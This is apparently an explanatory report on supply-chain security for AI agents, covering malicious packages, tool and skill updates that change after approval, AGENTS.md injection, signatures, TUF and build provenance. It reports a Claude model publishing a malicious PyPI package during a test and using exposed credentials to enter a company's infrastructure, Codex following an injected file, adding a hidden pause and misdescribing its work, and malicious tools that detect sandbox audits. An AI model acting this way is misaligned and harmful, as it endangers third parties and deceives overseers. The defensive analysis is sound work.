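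During the test, the model found setup instructions that listed a nonexistent dependency, according to SC Media. It then published a malicious package on the public registry, where it stayed for about an hour before PyPI removed it. *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the package ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's malware scanner. The scanner exposed credentials when it installed the package, and the model used them to get into the company's infrastructure.

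No established project lost control of its releases here. PyPI lets people publish new packages without prior review and reports 700 to 800 new projects a day, too many to examine closely by hand. The registry depends on scanners to find the malicious ones, and in this case a scanner was among the victims. SafeDep detected the first `agent-framework` release by analysing the file without running it. Installing a package can reveal more about what it does, but a scanner that installs packages has to be isolated and shouldn't have access to real credentials.

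Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers this case and three similar ones. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The motive makes little difference to registries, because an agent that can create an account and upload a file can attack other people's installations whether or not it believes they are real.

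### Exposure and reach

| Incident | Entry point | Exposure time | Known reach | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Overly powerful token in the build configuration | Days | An official release, but the payload failed to run | Reports from researchers, then a clean release |
| PromptMink, at least seven months | Attackers' own packages, with malware in their dependencies | Varied, with frequent replacements | At least one trading agent | No single event; the attackers kept publishing replacements |
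| Cline, February 2026 | npm token that Cline had failed to revoke, probably stolen through its issue-sorting agent | About 8 hours | Roughly 4,000 downloads | A clean release from Cline |
| Claude's package, disclosed July 2026 | New package on an open registry | About 1 hour | 15 systems that ran it | Removal by PyPI |
| agent-framework, November 2026 | Publishing rights, obtained in an unknown way | 31 minutes, then about 8 | At most 50 captured theft requests | Quarantine by PyPI, twice |

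The figures for reach aren't comparable. Cline's 4,000 is a number of downloads, but LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which links to a blog post of the same name, refers to 4,000 compromised machines in its title. A download count can overstate the number of compromised machines because automated builds may download the same package every time they run, mirrors and security scanners download packages too, and some machines never run the install script. It can also be too low, because a company may download a package once and then copy it to hundreds of machines from an internal server.

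Plate reports 418,545 Cline downloads in the 30 days up to the attack. At that rate, eight hours would normally bring about 4,650, so the 4,000 downloads may be Cline's normal traffic, including automated downloads. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft's threat researchers described a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. The uptick confirms that the script worked on some machines but doesn't show how many.

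Download totals for a whole project are even less informative. SC Media reports that a worm in the spring of 2026 compromised more than 170 packages "representing over 518 million downloads". That figure measures the packages' popularity, and most of the downloads were probably of clean versions.

The harm depends on what the code could reach, so even an exact count of affected machines wouldn't measure it. Several thousand unwanted copies of OpenClaw apparently did little damage. Claude's package ran on only 15 systems, but one of them gave access to a security company's infrastructure.

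## Tools and skills that change after approval

Agents usually ask for permission before they run a new tool, and many save the answer. If an agent stores the permission under the tool's name, that permission also covers every later version of the tool, whatever that version does.

The code editor Cursor had this problem in 2025. A project's configuration file could list MCP servers, each with a name and a command to start it. Cursor asked the user to approve each new server, but Check Point Research found that it tied the approval only to the name. Someone with write access to a shared repository could add a harmless server, wait for a colleague to approve it and then change the command, which Cursor would run without asking again. Version 1.3 fixed the flaw, according to MITRE's public record, *CVE-2025-54136* (2025).

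Even when approval is tied to the full command, the code it runs can change without a new approval. For example, a command that runs the newest version of a package stays the same when the package is updated.

Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Injection*, call this the "tool update gap". They classify attacks through tools by when the harmful part arrives and by what carries it out:

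| | The tool's own code does the harm | Text leads the model to do the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Present at first approval | A tool steals files from the day the user installs it | A skill contains malicious instructions from the start |
| Added by an update | A new version of an honest tool also copies credentials | A new tool description asks the model for an extra action |

A check at installation can catch harm that is already there. For example, the security company Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, by mid-February 2026. But an installation check can't catch harm that a later version adds.

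### An experiment on seven agents

Kan and colleagues tested malicious updates in Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. They wrote a harmless tool that tidies text, had each agent accept it, and then replaced it with a version that did the same job plus one unauthorised operation. The tool's name, description and inputs stayed the same, so the change was not visible to the model. If the extra operation failed, the tool suppressed the error and returned the tidied text as usual.

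There were three workloads, each with a different unauthorised operation:

- sending the contents of a file of fake credentials to a server
- placing an order through a test service
- overwriting a research note with specified text

In every case the user had asked the agent only to clean some text. An attack counted as successful only if the server, the ordering service or the note itself showed the intended effect. Each combination of agent and workload had 100 planned tasks.

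The researchers compared this attack with three baselines, which correspond to the other cells of the table above. For the text attacks, they edited the tool's description to include a request for an extra tool call. All seven agents used the same model, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Attack | Attack succeeded | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| Code, added by an update | 100% | 100% |
| Text, added by an update | 20% | 96% |
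| Code, present at approval | 0% | 0% |
| Text, present at approval | 3% | 10% |

(These are averages over the agents and workloads, to the nearest whole percent.)

The two attacks present at approval mostly failed because the researchers had added a review before first use. A Cisco scanner, using the same GLM model, checked each tool's code and description. It blocked the malicious code in all 105 rounds and the malicious text in 95 of 105. When it blocked a tool, the agent couldn't finish the user's task. In the update conditions, the scanner checked only the harmless first version, because the researchers deliberately did not repeat the review. None of the seven agents includes this scanner by default.

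The near-perfect success of the code attack is unsurprising, because calling a tool runs its code and nothing in this setup checked the new code. The researchers also switched versions themselves, using each agent's normal way of reloading tools, so the experiment shows what happens after an installation accepts a malicious update, but not how often installations would accept one.

Text updates were less reliable because the model had to decide to make the extra call. Claude Code made the call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none, even though both used the same model. Kan and colleagues suggest the agents' prompts may explain the difference. The 20% average also understates the damage. In the research-note workload, text updates changed the file in 42% of tasks but produced the specified text in only 14%. Most of the other changes destroyed the note by replacing it with the cleaned text,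 but didn't count as successes.

In the paper's headline result, the code attack succeeded 97.6% of the time while agents completed 95.9% of legitimate tasks. These figures match the averages over 42 combinations of agent, workload and model in the paper's tables. Half of these combinations are described above, and in the other half the agents ran the credential theft with the models Qwen-3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Attacks through text updates succeeded 85.1 percentage points less often over the same 42 combinations.

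None of these tests used a Claude, GPT or Gemini model. That probably matters little for the code attack, because the model only has to call the tool correctly. In a further test with a tool that computes statistics from spreadsheets, the attack sometimes failed because the model passed badly formatted data and the tool stopped before doing anything. A more capable model would make fewer such mistakes, so the code attack might work more often. However, a stronger model might refuse the extra request in a text attack.

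### What the defences caught, and what they cost

Kan and colleagues then tried checking each update before it ran. With readable code, Cisco's scanner rejected 98.3% of malicious updates and no attack succeeded. They next obfuscated the code with PyArmor, a program that makes Python code unreadable without changing what it does. The scanner then rejected only 6.7% of malicious updates, and the attack succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. (The two figures don't add up to 100% because some attempts ended for other reasons. In a few, for instance, the scanner had already rejected the harmless first version.)

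Obfuscation also let the attack work without an update. When the researchers submitted the obfuscated malicious version at first installation, the attack succeeded in 96.7% of tasks. Reviewing every update is only useful if the reviewer can understand the code.

The scanner rarely rejected harmless code. It accepted all 100 readable samples. Of 100 obfuscated samples, it rejected seven and reached no verdict on two.

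Two scanners for packaged skills did much worse. SkillFortify rejected every readable package and accepted every obfuscated one, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector accepted every readable package and rejected every obfuscated one. Neither could tell the three malicious packages from the 20 honest ones in either form. SkillSpector in effect banned unreadable code. That may be a sensible rule for open-source tools, whose authors have little reason to hide their code, but it would be much harder to apply to commercial or compiled software.

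A reviewer can also miss malicious code by reading only part of a package. In a smaller test, Cisco's scanner checked only the first 2,000 characters of each package and accepted all 15 readable malicious samples because the harmful part came later in the file.

Another defence measured how much each update changed the tool's file and blocked large changes. This works poorly because a malicious change can be smaller than a legitimate new feature. A limit strict enough to block all three malicious updates also blocked 22 of 40 legitimate ones, including all 20 that added features. When the limit was loose enough to accept every legitimate update, it blocked only one of the malicious ones.

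Finally, the researchers ran tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and monitored their behavior. This detected all 30 runs of malicious versions, obfuscated or not, and raised no false alarms in 30 runs of harmless ones. However, they also built a variant that checked for signs of this sandbox, and it attacked in all ten ordinary runs but in none of the ten audits.

In Kan and colleagues' test with long documents, this kind of audit took just under two minutes on average and cost less than a cent in model fees. That seems like little time and money for something that happens once per update, although they consider it a drawback that auditing took 6.3 times as long as reading the code. A bigger problem is that the sandbox is easy to evade.

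They recommend tying permission to a hash of the approved code and its dependencies, so that any change needs new approval. They also recommend restricting what a tool can do when it runs. Signed tool definitions extend the first measure to the text that the model reads. The restrictions are probably more important, because they can limit the damage even if a reviewer approves something malicious. For example, a text-tidying tool that can't open network connections can't send credentials to an attacker.

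### Changed descriptions and remote servers

An MCP server gives the model a written description of each tool, and changing that description changes the model's instructions. *MCP-38* (March 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, uses the term "rug pull" for a server that earns trust and then turns malicious. It says that MCP clients at the time did not alert users when a tool's definition changed. MCP lets a server announce that its list of tools has changed. According to *MCP*, a thread on Cursor's user forum, the client is then expected to fetch the list again. This updates the agent, but the user may never learn of the change.

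Many MCP servers run on their publisher's machines, so they can change without the user installing anything, as hosted models can. The user sees only the tool descriptions and the answers the server returns.

*MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that the latest versions of the servers it studied had modified 32.5% of their original tools and removed another 22.1%. Most of these changes are presumably ordinary development, and an agent that asked for approval of each one would interrupt its user frequently.

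The public MCP registry doesn't help much with spotting dangerous changes. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed there in August and found that the registry records each server's description, packages and network address, but not its tool definitions. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed "silently", meaning that the names stayed the same while a description or a destination changed.

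Most of the silent changes in that figure were rewritten descriptions, so it is less serious than it sounds. These descriptions are blurbs of at most 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions that a server sends to the model (Bharti 2026, *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*). Bharti followed the whole registry for 89 days and found that the blurb changed in only 3.3% of entries within 30 days, while 11.9% of entries changed in any way.

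Kraishan found that 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their registry name, and thinks most were routine migrations. But a takeover would look the same in the registry, and MCP doesn't notify existing clients of the move. Kraishan recommends that clients store the original host and ask the user to approve the server again if the host changes. This would interrupt few users, since only about 4% of servers with several versions had ever moved.

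Kraishan also searched the code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. The search relied on known patterns and would have missed disguised instructions, but the result suggests that crude attacks of this kind were rare among publicly listed servers.

Pinning a server's version doesn't keep its behaviour constant, because many servers pass on data from elsewhere. *ProbeID* (2026) tested 59 tools from 18 servers and repeated the same calls a day later. The responses from four tools had changed by more than their normal variation, and three of those tools belonged to a weather server. A monitor that watches for changed responses would have to allow for expected changes in data such as the weather.

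Non-malicious updates can also change what a tool call does. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If an agent asks the server to create a repository and specifies only a name, version 1.3.0 creates a public repository and version 1.4.0 creates a private one. The newer default is safer, but if the operator rolls back to 1.3.0 after the agent has prepared its call, the agent may publish code it meant to keep private. The agent can avoid this by always specifying that the repository should be private.

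A second example is DBHub, a server for working with databases. Version 0.22.2 allowed a call to change a database in read-only mode, and version 0.22.6 rejects the same call. The tool's declared inputs didn't change, so comparing them would not have revealed the difference.

### Instructions that change on their own

Some skills tell agents to keep fetching new instructions. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, offered a skill that told agents to download a file called `heartbeat.md` from its website every few hours and follow it. A user who read the skill before installing it would have seen this order, but not the instructions the file might later contain. Anyone who gained control of the file could have sent new instructions to every agent that still checked it.

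A dependency can also rewrite instructions already on the user's machine. Coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex look for `AGENTS.md` files, which describe a project's conventions, and treat them as trusted. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how the company's security testers exploited this in 2025.

The testers wrote a small library that appeared only to return whatever text it received, and used it in a program that printed "Hello, World!". When the library ran, it checked for an environment variable that indicated Codex and, if it found one, wrote a new `AGENTS.md`. On an ordinary developer's machine, it did nothing suspicious.

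The user then asked Codex to change the greeting. Codex followed the new file instead. It added a five-minute pause to the program and left the greeting unchanged, but described its work as though it had done what the user asked. It also added a code comment telling AI summarisers not to mention the pause, and the summary of the proposed change did not mention it.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on July 1, 2025. OpenAI concluded on August 19 that the attack did not significantly increase the risk that a malicious dependency already poses, and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment, because the library could already run its own code.

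OpenAI's argument is right about the machine where the library runs, but it doesn't cover how the harm can spread. The agent's edit goes into the project's own source code. If someone accepts it, the pause remains after they remove the library and reaches users who never installed the library. The attack still depends on people trusting the summary, since anyone who read the proposed code would see the pause.

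### Skills that turned malicious after becoming popular

In July 2026, an attacker used an update to turn a family of skills malicious. The skills were listed on skills.sh, a public directory run by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign.

On July 2, the attacker copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, into a GitHub repository with a similar name. The copy included Paperclip's genuine skills, which appeared on skills.sh by July 5. One of them already showed 2,264 installs while its text was still clean. On July 11, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to the skills. They kept their names and install counts, and ranked eighth on the site's trending list that day.

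The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, with an instruction to open the setup guide only if the agent needed to install or start Paperclip. The guide contained a command that downloaded a program from the attacker's server, ran it and deleted it. The program searched for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, and sent them to the attacker. Someone who read only the main file would have missed the command. The program itself wasn't in the guide either, so the attacker could replace it without editing the skill again.

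The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI. Security researchers spotted the first in under two hours and the second within one hour. The skills stayed malicious for about three weeks, until Zenity Labs found them late on August 1 and reported them. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. This was one campaign, but the contrast suggests that the scanning around PyPI worked far better than any checks on skills.sh. The PyPI packages were also easier to recognise, because they contained the credential stealer, whereas the skills contained only instructions for fetching it.

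The skills had a combined 1.7 million installs by the time they disappeared, but Zenity Labs warns that this is not a count of users. Several of the skills had nearly identical totals of just under 300,000 each, so many people or automated systems probably installed the whole set and the site counted them several times. The number of victims is unknown.

TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills, and hundreds of empty package names reserved, apparently, for later attacks. It also notes that removing a skill from the directory doesn't remove it from machines where it is already installed.

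### Copies that never receive fixes

People who installed the clean Paperclip skills before July 11 and never updated them may have escaped the attack. Most skills spread as copies, which usually stay unchanged. Like pinned dependencies, these copies also miss fixes.

In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) traced 2.2 million cases of a GitHub repository acquiring a skill. Only 20.9% of copies picked up a later edit to their source. Seddik cites earlier work in which copied code files received upstream security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. The two measures differ, because many edits to a skill are not security fixes and users may have good reason to ignore them. The method also often credits a large skill catalogue with copies that came from elsewhere. The exact percentage is uncertain, but the gap is so large that most copies probably miss fixes.

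Outdated copies are also hard to find. *Skills Are Not Islands* (Jia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a complaint from Claude Code users that copying a skill loses the record of its original repository and version. Names don't help much, since 58.7% of the 1.43 million skills in the study shared a name with another skill. The researchers also found copies of a known malicious skill, `clawhub1`, in someone else's repository.

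Skills that stay in a registry don't necessarily get fixed either. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March. Of the 3,128 skills whose dependency versions they could determine, 1,555 (about half) depended on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author first published the skill. A fixed version of the dependency was nearly always available by then.

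Six months later, 88.7% of the vulnerability listings that the researchers could recheck still applied. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had released a new version. A user who installed every update would still have had most of the vulnerabilities.

Few of these vulnerabilities were dangerous in practice, because input from an agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills. Li and colleagues found a more serious problem in the skills' own scripts, which in 315 skills let input from an agent run as a command or as code. In a sandbox, they exploited 21 of the 22 flaws they tried in skills' own code. Because updating dependencies would not fix these flaws, the skill's author has to correct the script, and the correction then has to reach every copy.

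## What signatures and signed metadata prove

When a fix arrives, there must be a way to check that it isn't a forgery. Claude Code's releases use a common method. For each release, Anthropic publishes a signed file, `manifest.json`, that lists the SHA-256 hash of the program for every platform. To check a download, the user verifies the file's signature, then computes the download's hash and compares it with the listed one. One signature covers all the programs because changing any hash in the file would invalidate the signature.

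A successful check proves that someone able to use Anthropic's signing key approved these exact bytes, provided the user has the right public key, which they can compare with the fingerprint in the setup instructions. The check doesn't prove that the version is current. The user specifies which version to verify, and any release since 2.1.89, the first with a signed list, will pass. An attacker who substituted an old release with a known flaw therefore wouldn't need to forge anything.

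A signature also does not show who used the key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two break-ins at Linux distributors in 2008. At Red Hat, an attacker got several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program, signed with the company's key, although special hardware apparently kept the key from being copied. At Fedora, an attacker broke into the server that signed packages. Fedora then sent out a new key in a package signed with the old one, which anyone who had stolen the old key could also have done.

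Correctly signed code can still be harmful. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed MCP tool that reads text in scanned documents. A hidden routine kept data from earlier calls and added it to later requests to the text-recognition service, which the tool was allowed to contact. They ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a defence from Meta that limits which files and servers a tool can reach. The defence's strongest configuration blocked a plain attempt to send data to an unlisted server, but all seven configurations missed the hidden leak in every trial. In a larger test, a list of permitted servers stopped all 71 variants that contacted an attacker's server and none of the 20 that used a permitted one.

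Aun and colleagues' defence runs each call in fresh copies of the tool and gives each copy only the data that its destination is allowed to see. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, while other defences and a weakened version of their own leaked data in 5.9% to 74.5% of runs. The defence limits what malicious code can reveal even if nobody recognises the code as malicious, but it doesn't stop a signed tool from sending a harmful command to a service it is allowed to use.

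### The Update Framework

Better signed metadata can show whether a version is current and limit what a stolen key is worth, though it can't show whether the code is good. The Update Framework, or TUF, is a specification for such metadata. Samuel and colleagues developed it from an updater for Tor, the anonymity network, because most updaters at the time trusted a single key. TUF divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

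- **Root** lists the keys that each role may use and how many of them must sign.
- **Targets** lists the files that clients may install, with their sizes and hashes. It can delegate some of them to other people, such as the developers of individual packages, who then sign their own lists.
- **Snapshot** lists the current version number of every targets list in the repository.
- **Timestamp** confirms, at frequent intervals, which snapshot is the newest.

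Every metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. Samuel and colleagues suggest that a timestamp file should last at least a day or two if mirrors copy the repository once a day, whereas a root file can reasonably last for years. The timestamp key has to be on a connected server because it is used to sign automatically, but TUF recommends keeping the other three roles' keys offline.

A client that looks for updates makes its checks in this order:

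1. **Root.** It starts with the root file that came with the updater. It accepts a newer one only if the version number is exactly one higher and enough of both the old and the new root keys have signed it. It repeats this until it has the newest root file, then checks the expiry date.
2. **Timestamp.** It checks the signatures, refuses anything older than the last timestamp it accepted, refuses any timestamp that names an older snapshot, and checks the expiry date. If the timestamp's version hasn't changed, there is nothing new and the client stops.
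3. **Snapshot.** The snapshot must match the timestamp, have enough signatures and not have expired. No targets list may have disappeared or gone back to a lower version.
4. **Targets.** The targets list must match the version in the snapshot, have enough signatures and not have expired.
5. **Download.** The file must match the size limit and hashes in the targets list. Only then does the updater get it.

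Suppose an agent's main program and one of its plugins come from different developers, each with a separate targets list. The installation has accepted snapshot 40, which records version 12 of the program's list and version 7 of the plugin's. An attacker controls the mirror but has no keys.

In a rollback attack, the mirror sends metadata from the time of snapshot 35, when the program had a known flaw. The signatures are genuine, but the client rejects the metadata because it has already received snapshot 40.

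In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps sending the files for snapshot 40 after the developers have released a security fix in snapshot 41. The version numbers don't decrease, so the client accepts them. But the timestamp soon expires, and the client then reports a possible freeze instead of treating its copy as up to date. It still can't get the fix from that mirror.

The mirror could also combine new and old lists. If snapshot 41 specifies version 13 of the program's list and version 8 of the plugin's, the mirror could send version 13 with an older plugin list. Both lists have valid signatures, but the client refuses the plugin list because its version doesn't match the snapshot. Without this check, the agent might run the new program with an old version of the plugin that still has a flaw the developers have fixed.

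The rollback check depends on the client's record of what it has already seen. An agent that starts each job in a fresh container may have only the record that came with the container image, so it has to rely mostly on expiry dates to reject old files. Those dates need a correct clock, because an attacker who can set the machine's time back can make expired files look valid. As Asokan, Nyman and colleagues (2018) point out in *ASSURED*, TUF also doesn't verify that the device has installed the update properly after delivery.

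### What a thief could do with each key

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do after stealing enough keys to sign for a role. The attacker must also be able to answer the client's requests, for example by controlling a mirror. (They called the snapshot role "release".)

| Stolen keys | Install malicious code? | Hide new releases? | Mix files from different times? |
|---|---|---|---|
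| Timestamp | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the snapshot, targets or root file expires | No |
| Snapshot and targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
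| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

For many projects, a stolen targets key is more dangerous than its row in the table indicates. If a server automatically signs a new snapshot and timestamp whenever a developer uploads something, a thief with the targets key and permission to upload gets both signatures without stealing the snapshot or timestamp keys. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that automation can leave the targets role with essentially full control over content. The targets keys therefore need nearly as much protection as the root keys.

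A thief with the timestamp key could also sign a file with an enormous version number, and clients would then reject the project's genuine files as too old, even after the project recovered. To prevent this, TUF has clients delete their saved timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces either role's keys.

The root role can replace any other role's stolen keys in the same way, by signing a new list. It can replace its own stolen keys if the thief has fewer than the number required to sign. Once the thief has that many, the safest assumption under TUF is that attackers have already installed malware, and the new keys have to reach users by some other route.

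### Requiring several keys

Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of getting each of three keys, and any two of them are enough to sign. The rule fails if the thief gets exactly two keys, which can happen in three ways, or all three:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

The risk is 0.725%, about a seventh of the risk with a single key. Requiring both of two keys would reduce it to 0.25%, but losing either key would then stop that role from signing until the project replaced the key.

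This calculation assumes that the thefts are independent, but in a small project they often aren't. If two of the three keys are on the same laptop, anyone who breaks into it can sign, and the risk is back to 5%. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together protect a project no better than one key would. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that one event, such as a break-in at the company's password manager, exposes all three keys, while the total risk for each key remains 5%. The rule then fails about 1.5% of the time, twice as often as the simple calculation predicts.

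People can also be the shared weakness. One administrator may be able to reset the accounts of all three signers. If the signers each approve whatever the build server sends them, an attacker who controls that server gets three signatures without stealing a key. Samuel and colleagues also recommend generating the keys with different software libraries, since a flaw in one library could make every key it produced easy to guess.

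### Movable names and signed metadata

Many of the channels that agents use select a version by a name that someone can later point to different code. The table compares three such names with signed metadata.

| What selects the version | Who can change the selection | What could expose an old version |
|---|---|---|
| npm tag such as `latest` | Anyone who can move the package's tags | Comparison with the installed version |
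| Git tag | Anyone who can replace tags in the release repository | Comparison with the installed version, or a saved commit hash |
| Branch head | Anyone who can change the branch | The branch's earlier history, if the installation still has it |
| Signed hash list for a single release | Whoever tells the installation which release to fetch | Comparison with the installed version |
| TUF metadata | Holders of enough targets, snapshot and timestamp keys, or enough root keys | Version numbers and expiry dates |

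npm's package signatures don't cover tags. If someone moved `latest` back to a vulnerable version, that version would still have a valid signature. Users can check these signatures with `npm audit signatures`, but npm's *Verifying registry signatures* tells them to install the packages first. The command can therefore reveal a bad package only after it is on the machine.

npm does use TUF for one part of this. Since *fix* (bdehamer, 2023), a change to npm's own code, the command has fetched the registry's public keys from a TUF repository belonging to Sigstore, a software-signing project. This makes it harder to pass off a false key as the registry's, but the tag still decides which version users get.

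Comparing a release with the installed version is a simple way to detect a downgrade, and OpenClaw does this before asking people to confirm one. Any such check must allow deliberate downgrades. But the comparison does not work for a package the agent has never installed, and agents frequently add new packages. A TUF snapshot covers the whole repository, so a client that has used the repository before detects if any package's metadata reverts to an older version, even if it has never installed that package.

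In the incidents described earlier, between July 2025 and November 2026, the attackers published something new or got Amazon to publish it, so none of these was a rollback or freeze attack. For agents, then, the most useful part of TUF is probably that it can separate permission to upload from permission to sign. In an early prototype for PyPI, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own signing role, with developer-held keys. Under such a scheme, Cline's stolen npm token wouldn't have been enough to reach users, unless Cline had kept the signing key with the token. The scheme wouldn't have protected Amazon Q users, because Amazon's own release process took in the attacker's code and would presumably have signed it.

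### Signed skills and tool definitions

A skill needs a signature over its whole folder, because the harmful part may be in a script or a secondary text file. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes a working system in which one signature file in each skill's folder covers the instructions, scripts and every other file there. By default, the check should fail if someone has changed or added a file. An option allows extra unsigned files, which is risky with skills because an agent may read any text it finds in the folder.

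NVIDIA says that signing doesn't prove a skill is safe. It signs skills after scanning and reviewing them. According to its *Agent skill trust pipeline*, the scan looks for dangerous content, an evaluation tests whether the skill is useful, and the signature shows that users received what the reviewers saw. A signature would help with skills that change after approval, but it wouldn't cover instructions that a skill downloads later, as Moltbook's skill did every few hours.

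The weak point is how users get the certificate used to check signatures. NVIDIA has them download it from the main branch of its skills repository. An attacker who took over that repository could replace both the skills and the certificate, and a new user's check would succeed. Someone who had saved the earlier certificate would notice the change. TUF avoids this by requiring updaters to ship with trusted root keys, although users still have to get the updater from somewhere safe. The steps in NVIDIA's guide also don't compare versions, so an old signed skill with a known flaw could pass.

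Signatures might help with copied skills, which often lose the record of where they came from. NVIDIA's signature file is copied along with the skill's folder, so users can still verify that NVIDIA signed a copy they find in a stranger's repository. But any local edit invalidates the signature. In the Paperclip campaign, the attacker could have signed the malicious skills with a new key, and the signature would have helped only users who knew which publisher's key to expect.

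Bhardwaj's SkillFortify, one of the scanners that Kan and colleagues tested, leaves signing to a later version but reserves space for signatures in its lockfile.

*Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (McCann, 2026) proposes that both the registry and the publisher sign each package, and that a project's configuration specify which registry's key is valid for which package names. Suppose a company keeps a private package called `@acme/utils`, and its package manager picks an attacker's package from a public registry because it has the same name and a higher version number. Under McCann's proposal, the package manager would reject the attacker's package because the public registry's key isn't valid for that name. This could stop an agent from installing from the wrong registry, a mistake that almost all the agents in Bagmar and Saraf's tests made. But an agent with permission to edit the configuration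 could change the approved key. McCann's threat model excludes stolen keys, so the design complements TUF's protections and doesn't replace them.

*InterSAGE* (2026) proposes that a tool's provider issue a signed description of the tool to one agent, after checking that the agent's permissions cover what the tool needs. Another agent can't reuse a copy of that description. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) cites several other designs for signed MCP messages and tool descriptions.

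Signed descriptions would let a client detect an unauthorised change to the text that the model reads. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) lists an attack in which a server goes back to a vulnerable version of a tool, avoiding the checks made on the newer one. The old description would still have a valid signature, so the client would also need version numbers or expiry dates to detect the rollback. If the tool runs on the provider's machine, its code can change while the signed description stays the same.

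### What agent updaters document

Anthropic documents different checks for different installations of Claude Code. On Linux, package managers such as apt verify signatures automatically. The macOS and Windows programs have platform signatures, and Apple also notarises the macOS version. For Anthropic's own installer on Linux, the documented method is to check the program by hand against the signed hash list. The instructions don't cover whether the background updater makes the same check, though it may well do so, since the list is already available.

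OpenClaw's *How an update runs* describes installing a new npm package in a temporary folder and comparing its files with an inventory before switching to the new version. This check should catch a damaged or incomplete installation. It is weaker against an attacker because the inventory appears to come with the package, so someone who altered the package could also alter the inventory to match.

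OpenClaw's check on pinned plugins is stronger. The updater refuses a pinned version if its hash differs from the one recorded at installation. That protects people who already have the plugin, but a first installation has no earlier hash to compare. According to OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), OpenClaw could also install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing any hash check until version 2026.4.8 fixed the problem in April 2026.

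OpenClaw's pages on channels and updates don't mention signatures. Those pages and Anthropic's setup page also don't mention expiring metadata or a requirement for signatures from several keys. Either company's software, or the package managers underneath, could still have these protections. An encrypted connection to the download server gives some protection against freeze and rollback attacks because it stops someone on the network from replaying an old response, but it gives no protection against an attacker who has taken over the server.

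## What build records prove, and the TanStack releases

A signature shows that someone with the right key approved a file, but not whether they built it from the project's public source code. Provenance is supposed to fill this gap with a signed record of which source, build service and workflow produced the package. A workflow is a script that the build service runs when something happens in the repository, such as a merge. In May 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of the TanStack JavaScript packages, all with authentic provenance.

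### From an identity token to a signed record

OpenSSF's *Build Provenance for All Package Registries* (2023), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, describes the process npm uses. For a project that builds its packages on GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service, it works like this:

1. The build asks GitHub for an identity token. This is a short-lived, signed statement of which repository, workflow and commit the build belongs to.
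2. The publishing tool writes the record, which includes the package's hash, its source and its build instructions.
3. The tool creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, the software-signing project. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to this particular build.
4. The tool signs the record and discards the private key.
5. The signed record goes into Sigstore's public log, where anyone could detect later tampering.
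6. npm checks the signature, confirms that the hash matches the package, and stores the record with it.

Users can repeat the check with `npm audit signatures`. The sample output in npm's *Generating provenance statements* covers a project with 1,267 packages, all of which have registry signatures but only 74 of which have build records. If that is roughly typical, an agent that refused every package without a build record could install few packages.

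The project has no long-lived signing key to steal, but an identity token stolen while the build runs is useful to an attacker. GitHub supplies the repository and workflow details in the token, so an outsider can't fake them. The file's hash, however, comes from software running inside the build, so an authentic record proves only that something inside that build signed for this file. OpenSSF warns that provenance doesn't make a package trustworthy, but it goes too far in suggesting that users no longer have to trust the build process.

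The same kind of token can replace a publishing password. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish a package. The workflow then presents its identity token to the registry, and PyPI returns a short-lived upload credential. npm has offered trusted publishing since July 2025 and automatically creates provenance for these releases, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Trusted publishing makes long-lived tokens like the one stolen from Cline unnecessary, but the project also has to block its old tokens, which npm has a setting to do.

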